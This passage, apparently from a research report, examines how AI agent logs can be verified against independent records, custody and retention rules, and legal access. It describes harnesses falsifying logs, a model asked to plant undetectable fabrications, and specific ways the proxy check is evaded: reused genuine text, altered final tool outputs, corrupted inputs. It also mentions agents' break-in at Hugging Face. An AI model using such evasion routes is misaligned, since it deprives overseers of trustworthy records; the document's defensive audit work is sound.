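- 84 runs with GPT-5.5, on three of the harnesses.

During every run, software outside the harness kept a second record. A proxy between the harness and the model logged each request and reply, and the sandbox logged the programs that started and the files that changed.

None of the sixteen frameworks in the audit, which include widely used coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, kept a log that an outsider could check. On a five-step scale, fourteen were on the lowest step because they either kept no durable log of the session or rewrote or deleted parts of the log in normal use. The other two kept an append-only log, and one of these added a checksum that it computed itself. No framework reached the next step, which requires a second writer. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, which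 excludes Claude Code, and it would miss a gateway that a company had added on its own network. It is therefore good evidence of what these products do by default, but less so of what careful companies do with them.

In the experiment, aider wrote 28 false logs and the hash chain verified on all of them, which shows why a better seal would not help. The second record, kept by the proxy, exposed all 28. Fourteen logs lacked the model's reply, which the proxy had recorded. The other fourteen contained an invented sentence, absent from the proxy's record, reporting that every test had passed.

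The second record also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves a log that contains neither the reply nor the refusal. In SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the team could not explain two. The harness did not carry out the calls it refused, so the logs left out attempts rather than changes. A reviewer may still need to know about an attempt. If a model had asked to delete a folder in a reply with several calls, the log would not show the request.

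The team found 33 logs, out of 365 unaltered ones, with gaps or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent. All 33 looked as orderly as the other logs.

### What readers could tell from the log alone

Before relying on the second record, Dai and colleagues tested how much a careful reader could learn from the harness's log. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers read logs and answered questions about them. Each reader also got two files that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the final change to the code.

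The readers had to say what fault the agent had addressed and quote the passages they relied on. A program then identified who had written each passage, and counted the quotation as corroborated unless the agent had written it. This standard is lenient because it includes tool output that the harness had recorded. The model readers also labelled their own quotations, so the team could compare their figure with the program's.

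For another question, the team took 115 logs from the Claude Sonnet 5 runs and removed, changed or invented one entry in each. Readers saw either the altered copy or the original and had to say whether somebody had altered it.

| Reader | Named the fault | Corroborated, by its own account | Corroborated, by the program | Altered logs it flagged | Clean logs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
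| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at naming the fault, but none did so in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. Much of the improvement came from the two outside files. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs with those files alone, and in 86% when the team replaced the harness's log with the sandbox's own capture of the run, which included what the harness had printed on the screen. This outside record was almost as useful as the log for naming the fault.

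All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The team had predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overrate it by at least 10 points on the GPT-5.5 runs, and the gap was 30. When five volunteers checked the program's labels on 100 quotations, they agreed with 82. Most of the other 18 were passages the volunteers could not find in the log, although the program had found them there word for word. Labeling errors at that rate could hardly explain the gaps of 46 and 55 points. Investigators who ask a model whether its conclusion has independent support should check the quotations themselves.

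Gemini noticed the most alterations, but it also raised many false alarms. If one log in ten had been altered, about half of the logs that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged would really be altered, compared with fewer than one in five of those that Gemini flagged. The volunteers missed more alterations than any of the models.

These rates apply to fairly careful alterations, and cruder tampering would be easier to spot. The team repaired its alteration script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown it beside the original. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked it out in 61% of pairs, slightly more often than chance.

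Missing replies were the hardest to detect. When the team asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected complete logs more often than incomplete ones: 11 of 14 faithful logs, compared with 8 of the 14 that lacked a reply. No reader can recover a reply that left no trace, though stronger models may well do better on altered text.

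The models were no better at naming the fault when they also had the second record. The team used a program, not the models, to compare the two records for alterations.

### What the second record revealed

The program splits the harness's log into passages of model text, tool-call arguments and tool outputs. It looks for each piece, word for word, in the second record, and then looks for the second record's pieces in the log. Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to find the pieces. Three of the five formats in the first tests also needed exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes or changes itself, such as an error message that it prints in the log before sending it to the model.

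| Test | Altered logs detected | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that aider falsified as it wrote them | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, read one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek runs are called held-out because the team wrote the rules for finding the pieces without using those logs. On these runs, the check detected 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. With only the exemptions that the team had named in advance, it also flagged 37 clean logs, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model. The team then extended an exemption to cover this, which cut the number of false alarms to one. That figure deserves little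 weight because the team made the change after seeing the check's errors on these logs.

The GPT-5.5 test avoids this problem because the team published the rules and exemptions in its code repository before the first run. The check detected 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 fabrications, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. It reported gaps in 15 of those logs, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls. The team also compared clean logs with the second record of a different run, and the check flagged every one, so its rules were not too lax to detect a mismatch.

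Zero false alarms in 84 runs is an excellent result, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a month would have 350 false alarms to investigate. The runs also covered only fourteen short programming tasks, so a long office task with many documents might produce harmless mismatches that the rules do not cover.

### Failures that the check misses

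The individual misses show where somebody who knew the rules would hide a false entry.

- **The last tool output of a run.** In one GPT-5.5 log, the alteration changed a failed test to a passed one in the final output. The model never received that output, so the proxy had nothing to compare it with.
- **Text outside the rules.** The check does not read users' prompts, and one invented passage sat in a prompt. Two other changes were in a display copy of a file that opencode keeps and no rule covers.
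- **Reused text.** The check asks only whether the second record contains a passage, so a genuine passage copied to a new place gets through.
- **Shortened text.** In one cline log, the exemption for outputs that cline had cut short also excused a false test result.

The check also missed four of the nineteen SWE-agent logs with dropped calls, because the missing pieces did not meet its thresholds. For opencode, it found only three of eight omissions when the team used its preregistered scoring script. It found the other five after the team decoded the database export properly, and the table's total of 52 includes all eight.

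The gap for users' prompts could matter in a dispute, because a harness could add an instruction and falsely attribute it to Alvarez, which would shift the blame from the agent to him. Even a check that read prompts could confirm only that the harness had sent this text to the model, not that Alvarez had typed it. A separate log from the chat interface could show whether he had.

To test whether reused text could evade the check, Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the second record, and asked it to add an undetected fabrication to each of 100 logs. The 35 attempts that reused genuine text all succeeded, and the other 65, which used new wording, all failed. This gap is serious because a harness could take a true statement that the tests had passed and copy it to a later point in the log, when they had failed. A stricter rule, which lets each passage in the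 second record match only one passage in the log, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs that the original check had accepted.

A harness can also corrupt the second record by giving the model false information. The team altered mini-swe-agent so that it replaced the output of a failed test with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. The proxy then recorded the same false result as the log. The operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. An exit code reveals much less about a document or a web page, because the harness can change a sentence in a page that a program fetched successfully.

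### Actions that bypass the gateway

A gateway can log only the traffic that passes through it. Dai and colleagues confined each agent in the GPT-5.5 runs to a closed network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. This is practical for a coding agent in a sandbox, but an office assistant with a browser, a shared drive and a dozen online services is much harder to confine. An employee may also connect it to another service without telling anyone.

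If several incomplete records exist, a reviewer can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) does this with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the activity logs contain 80 actions, the final state of the system shows the results of 60, and 48 actions appear in both. The logs captured 48 of the 60 actions visible in the final state, or 80%. If they captured the same share of all actions, the total is 100. The two sources together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

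Theodoro tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down the log-carrying programs for 15 to 45 seconds. The method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them as failures lowers the share from 97% to 90%. When Theodoro left out the final state and compared only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed entries from both logs. A second record is therefore much more useful if it fails for different reasons from the first.

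The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of an error. In earlier tests, Theodoro simulated losses from complete logs and measured how often the interval contained the true total.

| Condition | Intervals that contained the true total |
|---|---|
| Random losses, with exact identifiers to match entries | About 95% |
| Entries matched by what the action did, in two environments | 89% and 40% |
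| A tool that ran many actions in one call, which no log listed separately | 76% |
| Losses a fifth higher for actions that the final state could not show | 19% |

In the test of the action-grouping tool, the agent used the tool for 86% of its actions. Theodoro's main experiment had no adversary either, so the method is best suited to accidental loss. If an agent deliberately used a route with no recorder and then undid its changes, the estimate would be too low.

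### Who controls the second record?

A mail gateway run by the firm's own IT department is independent of the harness but not of the firm. If the same administrator can edit both records, she can delete an email from both and they will still match. Dai and colleagues likewise assume that the operator of their second record is honest.

They tested this assumption by asking the model's provider for its own copies of the calls. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the provider returned copies of all 708 calls, and each was identical to the proxy's version. For the later runs, it returned 192 of 268 calls with cline and 234 of 316 with opencode. These copies also matched, but about a quarter of the calls in the later runs had no outside confirmation. The provider's copy also doesn't protect against collusion when one company both provides the model and runs the agent.

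Each service that an agent calls can also keep its own evidence. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of what the service received and returned. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public transparency log. The company that runs the agent has no signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt.

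The service could still collude with that company and sign a false receipt. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since an action that really involved three of them should leave three receipts. For a similar reason, Sardianos and colleagues would require independent recorders in separate organisations before an investigation names a responsible party. But many actions involve only one service, so there are no other receipts to compare.

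A set of receipts can also be incomplete. An agent that deletes local files without calling a service leaves no receipts. The operator of the public log could also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera's remedies are to search several logs or to download and scan a whole log. The biggest obstacle is adoption, because services gain little from issuing receipts. Figuera reported in mid-2026 that no service issued them.

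### Encrypted traffic and shared accounts

Most network traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary gateway can log where a message went but not its contents. Dai and colleagues solved this by having the harness send its model requests to the proxy, which could read them before passing them on. This works for a service whose address the operator can change in the harness's settings, but it is harder to do for every website an agent might visit.

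A recorder on the agent's own machine can read messages before encryption. *AgentSight* (2025) describes such a system, and *AgentLoupe* (2026) extends the idea by linking each exchange with the model to the files and programs the agent then used. Both use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. *AgentLoupe* intercepts calls to two common encryption libraries, so it needs a different connection point for programs that encrypt their messages another way. It also captures at most about 128 kilobytes of each encrypted record. Anyone with full control of the agent's machine could probably switch the recorder off.

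When several agents share an account such as `mail-bot`, the reviewer has to compare the gateway's entries with all of their logs. She can still find an email that is missing from all of those logs, but she cannot tell which agent sent it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, would require each action to be linked to a person, a service account, a particular agent, a session and the permissions in force. The gateway has to receive these details with the request. If it copies them from the harness without checking them, its record of them is not independent evidence.

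### Cost and privacy

The overhead is modest for a single agent. Dai and colleagues' proxy added about one millisecond to each model call. Their second record needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks, because it includes a copy of them. In practice it used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the team kept each version. A Sello receipt takes about half a millisecond to create and occupies 467 bytes.

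An operator can require each entry to be safely on disk before the action goes ahead, but this limits how fast agents can act. Shaw measured a median limit of 58.5 decisions a second for each customer, because every entry had to wait for the one before it. The test ran on one laptop, so a server would probably do better. That speed is enough for one office agent but could delay a company with thousands of them. Agents also have to stop when the database fails, which is sensible for payments and outgoing emails but hard to justify for weather lookups.

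A second copy also doubles the number of places private information can leak from. The proxy in the Hearsay study stored the full text of every request, and at an ordinary firm that text would include clients' documents and perhaps passwords. An operator could store only hashes, which are enough to show that an entry is missing or different. With only hashes, though, the reviewer of the 9 March emails would learn that a file had gone to a private address but couldn't read the file unless somebody had kept it.

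Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, that key decrypts every event in it. Sello's receipts are also encrypted, but the public log still shows which service signed each one, and anyone who has the agent's access token can find all the receipts linked to it. If the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read the old receipts.

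## Custody: who holds the log, for how long and who can change it

A reviewer can compare the agent's log with the mail gateway's only if both still exist when the dispute begins. Even then, the comparison is weak evidence if one person could have edited both logs. To rule that out, the reviewer needs to know who has held each log since the day of the email and who could have changed or deleted it.

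The people who can alter a physical exhibit are usually the people who hold it, because tampering requires physical access. With a log, the two groups often differ. A firm's log may be on a cloud company's disks while twenty of the firm's own administrators can delete entries remotely. A log's custody history therefore has to list who had permission to change it as well as who held it.

### From the harness to the investigator

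The harness writes its entry about Alvarez's email to a file on its own machine, then sends it to the firm's central log store, which runs on a cloud host's servers. Each call to the model also sends the input to the model provider, which may keep a copy. Months later, an engineer exports some of the entries for an investigator.

| Handover | What to document | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harness to the firm's log store | The sending machine, the time of arrival, and who could edit the local file before then | Every entry number that the harness sent has arrived |
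| Harness to the model provider | The account, and the provider's identifier for each request | The identifiers in the harness's log match the provider's |
| Firm to its cloud host | Every account that could write or delete, with dates, and the setting for automatic deletion | The host's record of administrators' actions contains no unexplained changes |
| Log store to the investigator | Who ran the export, when, from which account and with what query | The number of entries, and a hash of the file computed at both ends |
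| Investigator to a court or another expert | Everyone who received a copy, and any change of format | The hash still matches the one from the export |

Firms tend to document the last two handovers best, although the log is often more exposed before them. If an engineer exports the March entries in September and hashes the file, the hash can reveal only changes made after that. For the earlier months, the reviewer has to rely on checkpoints, if the firm lodged any, and on the history of permissions. A list of current permissions would omit an administrator who left in June but may have been able to delete entries in March. The cloud host's record of administrators' actions is also useful because the firm's staff often cannot edit it, but the host may keep it for only a few months.

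### How an export differs from a disk image

When forensic investigators seize a computer, they connect its disk through a device that blocks writing and copy every block, including deleted files and apparently empty space. They hash the original and the copy, check that the hashes match, and work only on the copy. They don't need to know in advance which files will matter, because they can go back to the copy later.

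Investigators usually receive an AI log as an extract from a live system, and the party under investigation often writes the query that produces the extract. Seizing the whole store is rarely practical, since it changes constantly and may contain other customers' data. For example, OpenAI assembled the data for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

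A query can leave out important entries by accident. Suppose an auditor asks for every email the firm's document agent sent from 4 to 6 March. An engineer searches those dates for `send_email` entries from `doc-agent/2.4.1`. But the firm had upgraded the agent to version 2.4.2 on 5 March, so the export omits the email to the press address on 6 March. It also omits any emails the agent sent through a shell script. If the firm is in Singapore and the log store uses Coordinated Universal Time, the first eight hours of 4 March are missing too. The engineer and the auditor will still get the same hash for the export, because the hash covers only what the query returned.

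The auditor can reduce this risk by writing the query herself or watching the engineer run it. She should also ask for the total number of entries in the period, broken down by agent, version and tool, which would reveal the forgotten version 2.4.2. A second person can rerun the query later but may get fewer results if automatic deletion has continued, so the auditor needs to know the deletion setting before she treats a difference as suspicious.

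### Split custody

Evidence about a single run is often split between companies. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that its bash, text-editor and computer-use tools run in the customer's environment, and that the screenshots and files from computer use stay there. The model's inputs and outputs pass through the provider's systems. Anthropic's code-execution tool runs in a container that Anthropic hosts, and its data is kept for up to 30 days. If a customer uses a Claude model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, any retained data stays with the cloud provider, so the company that made the model may not have the inputs. Tools from outside vendors add more holders, and OpenAI warns customers that data sent to a third-party tool server falls under that third party's retention policy.

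Suppose the confidential draft went to the competitor's lawyer because a document in Alvarez's folder contained the lawyer's address and an instruction to write to her. The model provider's copy could show that the model received this document and output a request to send the email. It could not show that the email left the firm, since the provider sees only the result that the harness returned. The deployer (the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, here the firm) can show from its gateway that the email left, but its logs may not show what led the model to write it.

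A deployer can close most of this gap by having its harness save every input. But if the provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the deployer usually can't save the full trace. Only the provider then has it, for as long as the provider keeps it.

Joining the two halves is much easier if the harness has saved the provider's identifier for each request. Otherwise the reviewer has to match entries by text and time. The deployer's contract should also specify how quickly the provider will produce its half, and in what form. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers on information and technical access, but does not mention logs by name.

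### What providers keep, and for how long

Retention depends more on which of a provider's features the agent uses than on the provider itself. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a general limit of 30 days for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

| Provider | Data | Usual period |
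|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Responses stored through its Responses API | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI | Files in a hosted container | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic | Conversations held as "message threads" | At most 1 hour after last use |
| Anthropic | Prompts and responses of Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days |
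| Anthropic | Sessions flagged by its safety systems | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of agents that it hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' machines, available through its Compliance API | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |

The choice between these features can determine whether evidence lasts an hour or six years, though the engineer making it is probably thinking about speed and convenience.

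Thirty days is short compared with the time incidents take to become public. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026, and most dated from May or June. If an outsider learned on 16 October of an incident on 1 June, 137 days would have passed. A log kept for 30 days would have expired at the start of July, while one kept for six months would last until December. OpenAI may have found these incidents and saved the logs much earlier, but an affected person cannot ask for a log before learning that something happened.

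Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider generally stores no prompts or responses after returning the reply. But Anthropic may keep flagged content, and OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Some features also store data regardless of the contract, and Anthropic's API doesn't block them, so a customer can cause data to be stored just by using one. A reviewer told that a firm has zero retention should therefore still ask which features its agent used.

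Anthropic and OpenAI competed over the terms of these contracts in 2026. In June, Anthropic introduced its 30-day minimum because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for this kind of misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. Two weeks later, Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away after business customers objected. Anthropic's terms from November still make 30 days the default, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers' internal applications, so the headline overstates the change. Anthropic is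 also introducing a system that would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

Both companies are therefore moving towards custody by the customer. In OpenAI's design, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with the customer's keys, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of an alert. This is good for privacy, but it creates a problem for a third party harmed by the customer's agent, because the customer, whose conduct is in dispute, may hold the only readable copy. The customer could also make the encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key.

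### The AI Act's six months

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. These duties start on the same dates as the logging rule in Article 12.

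Both articles cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted by Osborne Clarke. If a vendor sells a hiring tool that runs on an employer's own servers, the employer controls the logs and has to keep them. If the vendor hosts the tool and the employer sees only a dashboard, the vendor has to keep them. If the tool also calls a model from a third company, that company's copy of the inputs is probably outside both articles, since the company neither provides nor uses the hiring tool. It could delete its copy after 30 days or never make one. The articles do not define control, so it is unclear, for example, whether a vendor that can open the employer's logs for remote support has to keep them too.

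Authorities can request a provider's logs under Article 21(2), which has the same limit. The logs may also have expired by the time authorities request them, even though Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in the third year might learn how the hiring tool was designed to log its decisions but find no log of the disputed one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar imbalance. Companies that sign it keep serious-incident reports for at least five years and safety records for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These are mostly the companies' own accounts, so they can't replace the logs.

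### The New York Times and OpenAI's chat logs

In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order included chats that users had deleted. The publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles, and deleting the logs would have permanently destroyed it. But users had been told that their chats would be erased, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* argues that these users had nothing to do with the case. The general duty to keep new chats ended that September.

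The dispute then moved to which logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The number came down to 20 million, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers, so it probably contained few runs of companies' agents.

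Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk, given the court's protective order. OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, in a memorandum of 24 November. Wang ruled for the publishers again in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she considered the logs relevant both to the alleged infringement and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*.

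OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that both judges rejected this. The publishers could not have checked what the search had missed, and the auditor has the same problem with the firm's query. Stein's decision is a modest precedent because he had to decide only whether Wang's rulings were clearly wrong or contrary to law.

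A random sample stops the holder from choosing favourable conversations and works well for estimating how often something happens, but it is a poor way to investigate one event. In a random sample of 20 million conversations from 1.4 billion, any particular one would have about a 1.4% chance of being included. A reviewer investigating a single email needs a targeted search, and has to check the search query rather than the sampling method.

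OpenAI has since complied. It says it first removed or masked personal information and restricted copying and printing. Masking protects users but changes the record, and the masked file will not have the same hash as the original. The holder therefore has to keep the original and document what it masked. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang postponed a decision on sanctions in March 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. These logs matter because later ones cannot show what the unfiltered system did.

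In 2024 the parties also argued over the reviewers' own work, which the Times was doing on machines that OpenAI had provided. The Times accused OpenAI of destroying data. OpenAI says that a change the Times had asked for wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was storing its searches, but that nothing was lost and the Times only had to rerun the searches. A reviewer who has to work on the other side's machines can avoid this kind of argument by keeping a separate copy of every query and result.

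### Preserving evidence after an incident

When an agent causes harm, the firm first has to stop it, but doing so carelessly can destroy evidence. Deleting the agent's container also deletes the files inside, and an engineer who immediately repairs a faulty approval check may make it impossible to see how the check failed. It is usually better to cut off the agent's network access and credentials, copy the container and its memory, and then shut it down.

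The firm also needs to issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting data that a court or investigator may need. The hold must cover automatic deletion and backups, and the firm must send separate requests to the model provider, the cloud host and the vendors of any tools. It should start with the data that expires soonest. OpenAI may keep the output of a background request for only about ten minutes, and an Anthropic message thread can disappear an hour after its last use, so a hold issued the next morning would be too late for either.

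Investigators also need an unchanged copy of the agent's configuration, including its standing instructions, tool definitions, policies and the documents it read. A firm that runs its own model can copy the weights, but a customer of a hosted model can only record the exact version and ask the provider to keep it. Without the same model, investigators cannot test whether it tends to repeat the mistake.

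Article 73 of the AI Act deals with part of this problem. After a serious incident, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider of a high-risk system must report it and investigate. Under paragraph 6, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The paragraph doesn't mention logs, and it is unclear whether it covers an urgent repair made outside an investigation. A leaked draft contract would probably not count as a serious incident.

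The normal reporting deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure. If they notice the incident at once and report it on the last day, a 30-day log would expire about two weeks later. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so the article may have little effect before then.

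The July 2026 amendments added a more direct power under Article 75a, which lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to retain all data and documents it needs to assess compliance. The power applies mainly when one company develops both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It is useful only if the AI Office learns of a problem before the data are deleted.

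### Should somebody else hold the log?

An outside custodian, such as an auditor, insurer or public archive, could receive a copy of the log as the harness writes it. The deployer could then not delete an entry from every copy or decide alone which entries an investigator gets. The copy would also survive if the deployer went out of business. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires member states to arrange for a bankrupt provider's technical documentation to remain available, but this requirement doesn't cover the provider's logs.

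Privacy is the strongest objection. An agent's log can contain private letters and medical details from people who have no part in any dispute, and the custodian would hold them all in case a few turn out to matter. OpenAI's customers process health data, financial records and business plans, and many object even to their model provider keeping a copy. A custodian that serves hundreds of firms would also be an attractive target for thieves. Firms worry about trade secrets too, since standing instructions and source code often appear in the model's input. Confidentiality rules help, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete them afterwards. But deletion can remove the last copy before somebody else needs it.

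The firm could deposit only hashes, which would avoid most of these objections but would not preserve the logs' contents. It could deposit encrypted logs and keep the key, but then it could lose or destroy the key when a dispute began. A better arrangement is to split the key into three shares, any two of which can decrypt the logs, and give one each to the firm, the custodian and an independent lawyer. A thief who broke into the custodian's systems would get only unreadable data and one share, and the custodian and the lawyer could open the logs under a court order even if the firm refused. Those two could also conspire to read the logs, so the firm has to choose people it trusts but who don't depend on it. This arrangement would not be worth the expense for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but it is easier to justify for agents that move money or handle patients' records.

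## Access: what the reviewer is allowed and able to read

Suppose the firm kept its log of the 4 March email properly. The harness signed the entry, the mail gateway's record matches it, and an outside custodian has held a copy from the start. The client whose confidential draft went to the competitor's lawyer asks what happened, and the firm replies that its agent acted on an approved request. The firm could have sent the same reply if it had kept no log. The client cannot check the reply, because every test of a log requires evidence such as the entry's text, its signature, a checkpoint or a second record, and the client has none of these.

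### Six grades of access

The table assumes a well-built log and shows which tests a reviewer could run at each grade of access.

| Form of access | Authenticity | Integrity | Completeness | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the audited party | No | No | No | No |
| Selected excerpts | For those entries, if they come with signatures | For those entries, if they come with inclusion proofs | Only whether those entries have all their fields | Only if the holder adds the history |
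| Redacted export | Only if the signatures survive redaction | Order and gaps; content only if the hashes survive redaction | Partly, if enough details remain to match a second record | Only if the export includes the history |
| Supervised reading on site | If she may run her own software | If she may run her own software | If she may bring or see a second record | Through permission records and interviews |
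| Direct queries | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can also query a second record | If the queries reach administrators' logs |
| Independent collection | For her own record | For her own record | By comparing her record with the log | For her own copy |

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would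 have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A firm can leave out its doubts in the same way when it summarises an agent's log.

Redaction can break the integrity checks. If the harness signed the 10:02:14 entry as a whole and the firm blacks out the recipient, the remaining text no longer matches the signature, and an auditor cannot tell the firm's redaction from a forger's edit. If the harness instead hashes each field separately and signs the list of hashes, the firm can remove the recipient and leave its hash in place. The harness should also add a random value to each field before hashing it. Otherwise a reader who suspects a particular address can hash it and check for a match.

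Readers of a redacted document also need to know how much is missing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's staff had read the evidence themselves, so they had much better access than the report's readers.

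On-site reviewers can see a lot more than most exports contain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. On-site reading is hard to repeat, because a reviewer who leaves with only her notes cannot show anyone else the evidence. To check integrity, an auditor may be better off with a few signed entries on her own computer than with the whole log on a screen that the firm controls.

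Independent collection, such as a recorder run by the auditor at the mail gateway, avoids this problem, but it has to start before the disputed action.

### Who chooses the search

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a firm's agents emailed outsiders without a valid grant. The firm searches its 10,000 agent runs from March for a warning that the harness writes when an email has no approval, and finds 12 runs. The auditor reads all 12 and describes them accurately. But they don't include the run that emailed the press address on 6 March, because the harness accepted a click in the chat window as approval and never wrote the warning. She can't discover this kind of failure from the 12 runs, however carefully she reads them.

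She can test the search by reading a random sample of the runs it left out. Lawyers who review large collections of documents call this an elusion test. If she reads 300 of the other 9,988 runs and finds no unapproved emails, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 9,988 contain one. Almost 100 runs could still contain one, so she would need a larger sample to rule out a rare problem.

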